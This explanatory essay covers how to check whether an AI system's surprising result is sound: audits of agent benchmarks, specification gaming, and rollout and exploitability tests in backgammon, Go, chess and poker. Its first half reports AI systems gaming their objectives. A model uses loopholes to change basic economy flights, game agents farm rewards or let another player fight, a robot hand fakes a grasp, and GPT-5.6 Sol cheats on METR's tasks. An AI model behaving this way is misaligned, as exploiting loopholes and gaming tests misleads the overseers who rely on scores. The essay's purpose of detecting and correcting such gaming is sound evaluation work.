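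The same sentence also supports calling it a loophole, because a rule that lets people change cabin "without changing the flights" seems to be about passengers who want a better seat on the same plane. If anyone can upgrade when they need a change, passengers have less reason to pay for flexibility in advance, and the airline loses revenue the restriction was meant to protect. The optional downgrade makes this worse, since a customer who gets the fare difference back has changed a basic economy flight for free. Customers would also have a reason to pretend to be upset if that made the agent look for a way around the rules.

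The good-service reading is reasonable if the customer keeps and pays for the upgrade. It is much weaker if the agent moves the customer back down, or cancels and rebooks only to avoid the word "modification". Under the answer key, all these versions counted as the same failure. A real airline could say which outcomes it minded, but this one is fictional, so nobody has the authority to settle the dispute.

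As a test, Anthropic rewrote the policy to say that it was intended to prevent any route to a modification, including indirect ones, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model would follow the restriction once it was clear, and had not simply been ignoring rules it disliked. It does not show that the original policy already covered indirect routes, and a company that wants a rule to cover them would do well to say so in the rule.

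Anthropic also fixed the loopholes in the airline tasks, along with several problems in the set-up and grading. The table shows three of its models' results on the original and corrected versions.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | +14.9 |

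On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 looked no better than Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.1 looked clearly worse than both. After the correction, Opus 4.5 was ten points ahead, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were level. Faults in a grader can change which system looks best because they do not affect every system equally. Anthropic was correcting a test of its own products, though it submitted the corrections to the benchmark's authors and advised against using the airline section to compare models.

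The original version of the benchmark, τ-bench, had similar problems. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for it, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, and the leaderboard kept the other 26. The page also notes that some answer keys break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling flights that the policy says an agent may not cancel. An agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks.

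### High scores that nobody wanted

Specification gaming is the reverse problem, in which the score is high and the result is bad. In the standard example, from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

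AlphaGo's odd moves helped it win, which is the objective in Go. The points in CoastRunners only stood in for winning the race, so earning them didn't show that the boat's odd behavior was sound.

Dharna and colleagues collected firsthand accounts of similar cases. Mikayel Samvelyan helped create a set of battles in the computer game StarCraft II, in which each learning agent controls one unit of an army. To help the agents learn, the designers rewarded them for damaging enemy units, including their shields. But the shields of Protoss enemies grow back. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. A hypothetical enemy with 100 health points and 50 shield points would provide 150 points of damage if the agents killed it at once. Stripping its shield ten times would provide 500 points, and the agents could then continue.

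His colleague Jakob Foerster describes runs without such intermediate rewards. The scores went up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the battles, they saw the units leaving the area where the agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently for them. This time the score measured roughly the right thing, but the agents could raise it in the simulator without learning anything about combat.

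### Telling a clever solution from an exploited score

To check whether a high score reflects the intended result, a reviewer should describe that result without mentioning the score, preferably before seeing the output. For CoastRunners, the description could be "finish the race ahead of the other boats", which the circling boat fails to do. For StarCraft, it could be "destroy the enemy units", which rules out the agents that kept their enemies alive. The agents that ran away could still pass, because the built-in player could destroy the enemy for them, so the description would also have to require the trained agents to do the fighting. Designers often discover such a condition only when a system violates it, so this check will miss some cases.

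The overseer can then change the score while keeping the intention. For example, anyone with recordings of the boat races could rescore them by finishing position. A strange but effective racing line would still do well, and circling in the lagoon would earn nothing. The new measure should not share the old one's weakness. In another case Dharna and colleagues report, people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged which showed it closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. More judges watching the same video would probably have made the same mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that let people judge depth.

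The most informative check is usually to close the loophole and run the system again. With a language model this may only require a clearer instruction, but an agent that learns by trial and error usually has to be retrained.

| Case | Unwanted behaviour | Change | New run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Red | An agent rewarded for seeing new screens stayed in the first town watching animated flowers and water. | The designer raised the threshold for what counted as a new screen. | The agent explored the rest of the map. |
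| StarCraft II | Agents let enemy shields recover so that they could damage them again. | The researchers closed the shield exploit. | Agents found a way out of the area they were meant to fight in. |
| τ2-bench airline | Claude Opus 4.5 changed basic economy flights indirectly. | Anthropic stated that the policy covered indirect routes. | The model stopped using the loopholes. |

If the system still achieves the intended result, as the Pokémon agent did, it did not need the loophole. If its performance collapses, the loophole was producing the score. If it finds another exploit, the overseer has to repeat the process. The overseer also has to avoid blocking legitimate solutions. An airline that banned all cabin changes would stop the upgrade trick but also turn away passengers who just want a better seat.

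The same checks apply, for example, to profit in a simulated business, and they remain useful even when a system's training limits such strategies.

### One model with three time horizons

Classifying a few outputs differently can change a measurement enormously. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep working.

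METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The article also says that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World gives the estimates under three ways of treating the runs with cheating.

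| Treatment of runs that METR classed as cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester discards those runs (three of the remaining five), and 80% if cheating counts as success. The tester would conclude that tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

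Leaving out the disputed runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. According to Transformer, excluding the runs would also have meant discarding data from some of METR's most informative tasks, which helps explain why the confidence interval is so wide.

The right scoring rule depends on what the measurement is for. A company deciding whether to give the model a week of unsupervised work needs to know how often it does the job within the rules, so it should count cheating as failure. That rule may be too harsh for someone measuring what the model is capable of, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting every exploit as a success is no better, since fooling a test does not show that the model can write the software. Closing the loopholes and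 rerunning the same tasks would give a more direct answer.

The true figure could be lower than even 11.3 hours, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication, because METR had received sensitive information for the evaluation.

### Reviewing passes as well as failures

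A developer who believes in a system will naturally look into its failures, and is less likely to question its successes. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks and the grader passes 60 of them. The developer checks the 40 failures, finds ten correct answers among them and announces a score of 70%. But six of the 60 passes were also wrong. Correcting both kinds of error gives

60 + 10 − 6 = 64.

| Review | Failures changed to passes | Passes changed to failures | Score |
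|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Failures only | 10 | 0 | 70% |
| Failures and passes | 10 | 6 | 64% |

The original score was four points too low. Every correction in the one-sided review was right, but together they made the score six points too high. Reviewing only the failures can never lower a score, so an increase afterward is weak evidence that the system is better than it looked.

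Published corrections often examine only the failures. The account of CORE-Bench describes regrading answers that the grader had rejected, but doesn't mention checking those it had accepted. An agent is unlikely to reproduce a paper's exact numbers by luck, so there may have been few false passes, but nobody can tell from the 95% alone. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it could not show how many of the other problems had tests too weak to catch a bad solution. An earlier version of τ-bench wrongly counted empty responses as successes, and a review of the failures alone would never have found this error.

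Anthropic instead checked answers that had been marked correct on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. When it let Claude Opus 4.5 search the web, it looked for signs that the model had found the answers online, for instance by visiting a site known to host them. Its staff reviewed each flagged case and marked the confirmed ones wrong. Because this kind of review can only lower a score, applying it more strictly to one system than to another is unfair, even if every decision is correct. Anthropic acknowledged that it had improved its methods for this model, which may affect comparisons with its earlier ones.

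A blind review of both passes and failures avoids most of these problems:

1. Before anyone looks at the outputs, the people who own the task write down the intended result and which methods would break the rules.
2. An organiser takes all the passes and failures, or a random sample of each, and shuffles them together. The organiser removes the original marks and the names of the systems.
3. Two reviewers independently judge each output against the written statement. They can call it correct, wrong or impossible to judge because the task is faulty.
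4. A third reviewer, who also can't see the original marks, settles disagreements.
5. The organiser reveals the marks and applies the corrections to every system in the comparison. If a task is faulty, the organiser removes it for all of them, including any system that passed it.

The organiser can also mix in outputs whose correctness is known, to measure how often the reviewers make mistakes. Blinding is imperfect, since an experienced reviewer may recognise a system by its style, but it still prevents reviewers from searching for reasons to reverse a failure.

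For a large test, a sample is enough. Suppose a grader passes 6,000 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers check 300 random passes and 300 random failures. They find that 10% of the passes are wrong and 25% of the failures are right. The corrected score is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.64,

or 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 67%. The organiser has to weight the two samples by how common passes and failures are in the whole test. Simply pooling the 600 reviewed outputs would give 57.5%, because failures make up half of the sample but only 40% of the test.

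The reviewers will still disagree about some outputs because they want different things, as with the airline upgrade. The organiser should report those outputs separately and give the score under each reading.

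## Testing a surprising move in Go, chess and backgammon

In Go, chess and backgammon, both players see the whole position and the rules settle who has won. An overseer who doubts a move can set up the same position again and try something else. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the objective. Winning, winning by a lot and beating one particular person can each favour a different move.
2. Name the alternative, which is the move the objector would have played.
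3. Search both moves more deeply. Put each one on the board and give the program the same amount of search from each resulting position.
4. Repeat the search with an independently trained program.
5. Play both moves out many times and compare the results. Playing a position out in this way is a rollout.

The objector should name the alternative before seeing any results. A typical backgammon decision has about 20 legal moves, and if you compare the program's choice with all of them, one will often look better by luck. The equal search in step 3 matters most in Go, where a program mostly searches the moves it already rates as likely, so its estimate for a neglected move may be based on a handful of positions.

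Rollouts suit backgammon best, because the dice make every game different. A Go or chess program that always chose its top move would play the same game each time, so the tester has to add variety, for instance by letting the program pick at random among moves it rates almost equally. Those games still resemble one another, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand independent games. Testing one move at a time works very poorly in poker, because a good player has to vary the same decision at random.

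### The opening that backgammon experts gave up

In backgammon each player moves 15 checkers along a track of 24 numbered points, according to the dice, and the first to take them all off wins. If a checker is alone on a point, an opponent who lands there hits it and sends it back to the far end of the board. A normal win earns one point. A gammon, in which the loser has not yet taken off any checkers, earns two, and a rare backgammon earns three. The equity of a position is the average number of points a player can expect from it.

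Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to estimate equity by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how it changed expert play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by slotting, which means using the 1 to move a single checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. The opponent would often hit that checker, but if it survived, the player could quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon rated splitting higher, which means using the 1 to move one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point.

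In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an article on TD-Gammon in the magazine *Inside Backgammon*. It included a rollout by the program in which slotting did worse than splitting. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995 splitting had almost completely replaced slotting in tournament play.

An overseer could not have settled the question from the program's record. In late 1991 the first version of TD-Gammon played 51 games against three leading players, including Robertie, and lost by 13 points in total, about a quarter of a point per game. An overseer who sided with the stronger player would have kept slotting, even though TD-Gammon was better than the experts at this particular decision. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top ten players, analysed dozens of its games and found its play similarly uneven. He rated its judgement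 in vague positions far above his own, but he could still beat its technique in some simpler ones.

Tesauro gives a more striking example from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He moved two checkers from the 8 point to the 4 point, hitting an opposing checker, and two more from the 11 point to the 7 point. Three world-class commentators approved of the play. TD-Gammon agreed about the first two checkers but would have moved the other two from the 21 point to the 17 point.

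Experts would normally have rejected this play at once. They considered the 21 point a better defensive foothold than the 17 point, and they wanted checkers on the 7 point to block the opponent. But in TD-Gammon's rollout, its own play came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point. According to Tesauro, most experts accepted the result and concluded that they had undervalued the 17 point.

TD-Gammon ran both rollouts on its own suggestions, so neither was an independent check. The opening had some outside support from tournaments, although a few successful events are weak evidence about one early move. There is less evidence for the 4-4 play. Sylvester was also playing a match, where the first player to reach a set number of points wins, and a gain in average points does not always produce an equal gain in the chance of winning.

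The doubling cube raises a similar problem. In normal play either player can offer to double the stakes, and an opponent who refuses loses the current stake. Dahl (1995), in *Rollout Techniques*, points out that most programs estimate equity without the cube, which is not exactly what a player needs. In one rollout in *Answers to Chow's Checkerplay Challenge #3*, for example, the win and gammon rates imply an equity of about −0.26 without doubling, but the reported equity, with the cube in play, is −0.348. That difference is several times larger than the gap between many competing moves.

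### How many rollouts a small difference needs

Suppose the program's move wins 51% of its rollouts and the expert's move wins 49%. Chance alone can easily produce this difference. If a tester plays each move out *n* times and both win about half their games, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*) = √(0.5/*n*).

At *n* = 1,000, the standard error of the difference between two moves is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points either way. A common mistake is to use the margin for one move, which is only 3.1 points. Backgammon Galore's index *Backgammon Articles* describes an article explaining that comparing two plays requires a joint standard deviation.

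An observed difference *d* reaches the 95% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which gives *n* = 0.5 × (1.96/*d*)². For a difference of two percentage points, *n* is about 4,800 for each move. But if the true difference is two points, the observed difference will be smaller about half the time and miss the 95% level. To detect it four times in five, a tester has to replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises *n* to about 9,800.

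| Difference in win rate | Rollouts per move to just reach the 95% level | Rollouts per move to detect it four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 390 |
| 5 points | 770 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 4,800 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 19,200 | 39,200 |

Halving the difference quadruples the work. A few hundred games are enough to expose a blunder, but they cannot separate two good moves.

Backgammon scores vary more than a simple win or loss, which makes small differences even harder to detect. Tesauro and Galperin (2025), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a 1996 paper since put online, note that competing plays often differ by about 0.01 points and suggest 10,000 or more games per play to find the best one. That seems too few for much confidence. In their own tests, an average over 5,000 games had a standard deviation of about 0.02 points. With 10,000 games per play,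 the difference between two plays would also have a standard error of about 0.02, twice the gap. Reaching the 95% level would take roughly 150,000 games per play. By the same arithmetic, about 1,500 should be enough for the tenth of a point in Sylvester's position.

Modern programs need fewer games because they estimate how lucky each roll of the dice was and subtract that luck from the result, a method known as variance reduction. The rollout in *Answers to Chow's Checkerplay Challenge #3* used 1,296 games, with a reported margin of error of 0.011 points in equity. If that is a 95% interval, a rollout of the same position without variance reduction would have needed around 50,000 games, even with no doubling cube.

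### Errors that more games do not remove

More rollouts reduce the effect of luck, but they do not correct bad play by the program that finishes the games. If the program misplays the positions that follow one move, that move will look worse than it is, no matter how many games the tester runs.

Tesauro and Galperin measured how much the player matters. They had several programs choose moves in about 800 test positions, first directly and then by rolling out the candidate moves, with the same program playing both sides. They graded each choice using earlier rollouts by TD-Gammon. The table gives the average equity lost per move, in points.

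| Program that played the games out | Loss when choosing directly | Loss when choosing by rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Small network with added noise, about beginner level | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| The same network without noise | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| Small network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |

Even random play gave useful information, since rollouts cut its loss by more than half. But the remaining loss was over ten times that of the better networks. Because random games take the least computation, a tester might be tempted to make up for their poor quality by running more of them.

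A weak program can judge moves better than it judges positions. TD-Gammon's equity estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, as much as the whole advantage it estimated for its 4-4 play. Tesauro explains that it could still rank moves well because the candidates all come from the same position and look much alike. If the program overrates one candidate by 0.12 points, it will probably overrate another by nearly as much, so the errors mostly cancel. They cancel less well when two moves lead to very different kinds of game, and that difference is often why a move looks surprising.

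Tesauro and Galperin were also suspicious of their own best result. TD-Gammon's network, choosing moves by shortened rollouts, lost only 0.0018 points per move, compared with their estimate of 0.005 to 0.006 for the world's best players. But the same network had been used to score the moves, so any error it made consistently would have affected both its choices and the scores.

Another program can expose such an error. *Snowie 4*, a review of old games with a newer backgammon program, contains a position with three candidate plays. An earlier program, Jellyfish, had ranked one of them first by 0.002 points, a margin too small to mean anything. Snowie, at its strongest playing setting, ranked that play last, 0.05 points behind its first choice, which suggests that the play was a small mistake.

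Rolling out every position with a second program takes a lot of computing, so a tester can first screen the positions with a quick analysis. *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots* describes how a reader rechecked a book that relied on Jellyfish. He entered all its positions into eXtreme Gammon, the strongest program in a 2010 comparison. Where the quick analysis suggested a problem, a friend ran a full rollout. This method catches disagreements between the two programs but misses any error they share.

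A second program's agreement can be much weaker evidence if the two programs share errors. Suppose each program misjudges 10% of surprising moves. If their errors are independent, there is about a 1% chance that both are wrong when they agree. If the second program repeats 60% of the first one's errors, that chance rises to between 6% and 7%.

Programs that learned in similar ways are likely to share errors. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that several other programmers had repeated TD-Gammon's success with self-taught networks. Players therefore had more strong programs to consult, but many had learned by the same method. Tesauro warned in 1995 that a program playing itself in a game without dice might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that worked against itself. Dice push a backgammon program into unfamiliar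 positions. Go has no dice, and the ring attack on KataGo used a kind of position that self-play had apparently neglected. A second Go program is most useful if it learned from different games, such as human ones, and a strong human should also look for a refutation.

### Moves that look slack

A program that maximises only its win probability may give away points when it is ahead, as AlphaGo did in Seoul. The overseer should judge such a move by comparing the chance of winning before and after it. If that chance is unchanged, the lost points don't make the move an error when the goal is only to win.

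KataGo plays fewer moves like this, because it also predicts the final score and adds a small bonus for points to what it maximises. A simplified version of the rule is

value = P(win) + *w* × *S*,

where *w* is a small weight and *S* rises from 0 to 1 as the expected margin grows. Suppose *w* is 0.1. A move that wins 99% of the time by a point or two, with *S* = 0.1, has a value of 1.00. Another wins 98.8% of the time by about 12 points, with *S* = 0.6, and has a value of 1.048. A program that cared only about winning would choose the first move, and this one chooses the second. But a move that wins 80% of the time by 20 points, with *S* = 0.8, is worth only 0.88. The bonus decides between moves that are about equally safe without making the program gamble for a bigger win. These numbers are invented, and KataGo's actual formula is more complicated.

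Indifference to the margin is therefore a less convincing explanation for a slack-looking move by KataGo than for one by AlphaGo. It is still possible, because safety can outweigh the bonus. *When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026), a study of Korean Go commentary, quotes a commentator telling viewers that "even if the point gap shrinks, Black's chances of winning rise". Go broadcasts often show both the point gap and the chance of winning, so this is easy to check. If a move loses points but raises the chance of winning, the program has probably simplified the game. If both fall compared with the alternative, the objection is worth testing.

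### How a chess site labels mistakes

Chess programs usually score a position in units of roughly one pawn, so +2.4 means White is better by about two and a half pawns. A drop from +1 to −1 turns a good position for White into a bad one, while an equal drop from +9 to +7 leaves White winning easily. Lichess, a free chess site, therefore converts scores into winning chances before it labels a move.

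In the Lichess forum thread *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?*, users who read the site's code explain how it classifies moves. The chess engine Stockfish scores the position before and after the move. A formula fitted to the results of tens of thousands of games on the site converts each score into a winning chance. If that chance falls by at least 0.1, the move is an inaccuracy; at 0.2 it is a mistake, and at 0.3 a blunder.

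The users take 0.3 to mean 30 percentage points, which is right only if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Using that reading, one of them describes a move that lowers the score from +2.4 to +0.6. If players win 74% of games from the first position and 53% from the second, the move lowers the win rate by 21 percentage points and counts as a mistake. If a deeper search raised the second figure to 55%, the drop would be 19 points and the move would count only as an inaccuracy.

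The conversion also hides some bad moves. A player whose winning chance is already below 0.3 cannot lose another 0.3, so even giving away a queen won't count as a blunder. The site has a separate rule for forced checkmates, which catches some of these cases but adds another problem. One user describes a game in which Stockfish, searching very deeply, rated a rook capture by White the best move by far, leading to checkmate in seven moves. The site's own analysis, which probably did not search far enough, found no forced mate after the capture and scored the position at +8.6. The user points out that the site would have marked even Black's best reply as a mistake, because the reply would appear to allow a checkmate that was already unavoidable.

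That would be a grading error, and a player who trusted the label would look for a better defence that did not exist. Before accepting such a label, the player should search the positions before and after the move to the same greater depth. If the label changes, the shallow search caused the error.

### Sound moves that a person should not play

Stockfish's score depends on how strongly the engine could continue, whereas Lichess's winning chance reflects the results when people played on from positions with similar scores. A move can therefore be sound by Stockfish's score but poor by Lichess's winning chance.

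Suppose move A wins 60% of the time if the player finds every move in a difficult follow-up, but 30% if they miss one. Move B wins 55% of the time with simple play. A program that always finds the follow-up should choose A. A person who finds it 70% of the time would win 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% of games with A, so they should choose B.

Commentators make this distinction during games. Kwak quotes one who says that a move takes the chance of winning to 55%, "but a human cannot really play it that way". The objection is about what a human can play, not about an error by the program, so a deeper search would not answer it.

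A tester choosing a move for a person should have players of about that person's strength finish the rollouts. The opponent's strength also matters, because a move with a hidden refutation may lose to a perfect player but beat nearly everyone else. The objective should therefore specify the strength of both sides from the start.

### Engine numbers in Korean Go commentary

These tests used to take hours of professional review, but now a Go program can suggest a move and estimate the chance of winning in seconds. Kwak studied how this affected public discussion of the game in 609 YouTube videos from 2016 to 2025, about 1,900 hours of footage. He searched automatic transcripts for mentions of AI and of its measurements, such as winning chances and precise point gaps. He also measured how often the graph of winning chances was on screen.

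In a sample of 54 television broadcasts from 2021 onwards, the graph was visible about 98% of the time. But on BadukTV, the channel with the longest record, only 2.63% of sentences in that period mentioned AI or its numbers, up from 0.38% in 2016 and 2017.

Commentators also changed how they referred to the program. In the early period, 76% of these sentences on BadukTV named AI without citing any of its measurements. One commentator said that AI clearly had weaknesses that nobody had yet been able to find. By the last period, that share had fallen to about 50%, and 46% of the sentences gave a number or mentioned the graph without naming AI. On channels run by individual players, 71% did so.

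Kwak thinks this suggests that the program's judgement has become a normal background to expert talk. Broadcasters may instead see no need to name the source of a graph that everyone can see, and he acknowledges that transcripts cannot show which explanation is right. His sample also favours popular videos of major matches. The study does not measure whether the commentators judged moves better or worse than before.

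A professional commentator's agreement with a program can be hard to interpret. On some channels the program's suggested moves appear on the board. When the commentator points at one and says "This side looks good", viewers cannot tell whether that is the professional's own judgement or a reading of the display. If it is a reading, the professional and the program count as one opinion, and both will be wrong if the program misjudges the position.

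Viewers sometimes challenge the program. In a small sample of live chats, 20% of messages sent around the time commentators mentioned AI or its numbers also referred to AI, compared with 6% at other times. Most of these messages deferred to it, and one called its judgement "the proof", but another viewer concluded KataGo's reading was weak. An overseer who wants a useful second opinion from a professional should hide the graph, ask for a judgement and a preferred alternative, and only then show the program's numbers.

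## Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy: judging the whole strategy

Both players in chess see the same board, so a reviewer can judge a move by the position it leads to. Poker players hide their cards, so an opponent has to guess from a bet which hands the bettor might have. The value of the bet therefore depends on what the bettor would have done with other hands. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this holds wherever players have hidden information. A reviewer of such a game has to judge the whole strategy, because the same action can be right in one strategy and wrong in another.

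### One bluff for every two strong hands

A bluff is a bet with a weak hand, meant to make the opponent fold. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the bettor can either bet 100 or give up the pot. Half of the bettor's hands are strong and always win, and the other half are weak and always lose. The opponent can fold, which concedes the pot, or call by putting in another 100 chips.

A call risks 100 chips to win 200, the pot plus the bet. If a share *b* of the bets are bluffs, a call gains on average

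200*b* − 100(1 − *b*),

which is zero when *b* is one third. With one bluff for every two strong hands, the opponent does equally well by calling and folding. The bettor can achieve this with a mixed strategy, one that chooses between actions at random with set probabilities: always bet a strong hand, and bet a weak one half the time. The table shows the bettor's average winnings per hand, in chips.

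| Bettor's strategy | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 50 | 100 |
| Bluff with half of the weak hands | 75 | 75 |
| Bluff with every weak hand | 100 | 50 |

An opponent who works out the strategy will choose the reply that costs less, so only the middle strategy guarantees 75.

If the opponent calls half the time, a single bluff from that strategy wins 100 chips as often as it loses 100, so its average value is zero, the same as giving up. It gains 20 chips on average against someone who calls 40% of the time and loses 20 against someone who calls 60% of the time. The cards and the bet are the same in all three cases, so they aren't enough to judge the bluff, and whether the opponent called this time is even weaker evidence.

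To judge a strange bluff, the overseer should ask for the probability of each action the program could take with every hand it could have held at that point. Counting bluffs during play is slow because the count varies by chance. In 30 bets, the balanced strategy bluffs 10 times on average, but the count often falls anywhere from 5 to 15.

### Libratus's very large bets

In January 2017 a program called Libratus played four top specialists at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players can bet any number of their chips. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview about the match with Noam Brown, who led Libratus's development. He says that with $100 in the pot, a person might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Top players had long ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players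 who go all in for no reason.

The bluffing example helps explain why a huge bet can be sound. For a bet *B* into a pot *P*, the balanced share of bluffs is *B*/(*P* + 2*B*), which rises towards one half as the bet grows. If the bettor bets 900 instead of 100, the balanced strategy has nine bluffs for every ten strong hands and earns 95 chips per hand instead of 75. In real poker the opponent sometimes holds the better hand, and a huge bet then loses far more than a small one, so overbets suit only some situations. A bad player can go all in just as Libratus does, but a strategy without the right mix of hands is easy to beat.

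*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) reports that the poker program Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand over 120,000 hands and 20 days. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. The reported statistical significance of 99.98% implies a standard error of about 40 mbb and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 70 to 225 mbb. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on another poker program, reports that professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin.

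It takes this many hands because poker involves so much luck. In an earlier match against four professionals, the program Claudico lost by more than 90 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes even that result as not quite conclusive.

The margin measures Libratus's whole strategy, so it does not show how much the overbets contributed. Brown reports that the experts left the match saying they would overbet more, and that the practice has since become much more popular in high-stakes games. He also gave the players a log of all the program's hands each evening, so they could check how often it was bluffing, and they still lost. This is good evidence that the overbets were not a blatant fault, though it comes from the program's developer. To measure their value, a tester could cap bets at the size of the pot, compute a new strategy under that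 limit and play it against the original. Deleting the overbets from the old strategy would not be a fair test, because the remaining bets would no longer have the right mix of hands.

Brown took the experts' long pauses as a sign that Libratus was playing well. A balanced bet makes calling and folding equally attractive, so it should make the decision hard. But people also hesitate over an unfamiliar bet that they could safely call every time.

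### What low exploitability guarantees

A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. In the bluffing example, the bettor can guarantee 75 chips per hand, so never bluffing has an exploitability of 25. In a full game of heads-up poker, the players take turns in each position, so neither has a lasting advantage. A strategy with zero exploitability at least breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy completely. A strategy with an exploitability of 5 mbb loses at most 5 mbb per hand on average.

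This guarantee holds only in two-player games where whatever one player wins, the other loses. It doesn't cover the result of any single hand, and the balanced strategy may not earn the largest possible profit. Against someone who always folds, for example, the balanced bettor makes 75 chips per hand, while constant bluffing would make 100.

Low exploitability also doesn't rule out rare blunders. A strategy with an exploitability of 1 mbb per hand could contain a play that comes up once in 10,000 hands and loses ten big blinds each time. An overseer who doubts a rare play still has to examine it, though a common play cannot lose nearly as much each time.

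Exploitability is impractical to calculate exactly in full-sized poker, so researchers build an opponent that looks for good replies to a known strategy. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) describes a fast method of this kind. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, so a large win proves that the strategy has a weakness, but the strategy may still be highly exploitable if the opponent wins little. A program that always folds loses 750 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, while less than 24 mbb per hand separated the best three programs of a 2016 competition when they played each other. Despite these close results, all three could still have had large weaknesses that none of them exploited.

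The guarantee no longer holds with more than two players, because two opponents can gain together at your expense. Suppose three people each secretly choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one coin. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average, and nobody can do better by being the only one to change strategy. But if the other two secretly agree to make the same random choice each round, you will be the odd one out half the time and lose one coin per round on average, whatever you do.

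### Pluribus and the removal of luck

Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, played six-player poker, where no such guarantee applies. In the main experiment it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. In a "donk bet", a player who has only called in one round of betting opens the next round with a bet. Most people regard this as a weak move, but Pluribus did it far more often than the professionals, according to Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*.

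Pluribus lost an average of 70 mbb per hand over those 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 88, so the raw result was too uncertain to establish whether it was better or worse than its opponents. Its developers used AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from each result, and arrived at +48 mbb per hand with a standard error of 25.

AIVAT starts with an estimate of what each situation is worth. For example, if a hand is worth 400 chips when a certain card comes, which happens a quarter of the time, and nothing otherwise, it is worth 100 on average before the card is dealt. If the card comes, AIVAT subtracts the lucky gain of 300 from the result. If it does not, AIVAT adds 100. These corrections average zero, so they make the program's results vary less without changing the expected result. Poor estimates remove less luck, but they do not favour either side.

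AIVAT can also correct for the program's own random choices, such as bluffing when an opponent happens to have a strong hand. Finally, it averages over the other hands the program might have held, since opponents who could not see its cards would have acted the same way. The original paper, *AIVAT* (2016), reports that the method cuts the standard deviation to about a third in a real game, so a tenth of the data gives the same precision. For Pluribus, the reduction in standard error was equivalent to playing about 12 times as many hands.

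The corrected result is modest evidence that Pluribus's whole strategy was better than the professionals'. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +97 mbb, and a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning gives a probability of about 3% that luck alone would produce a result this good. This is enough to reject the view that Pluribus's −70 showed weak play, but it doesn't show whether the donk bets helped.

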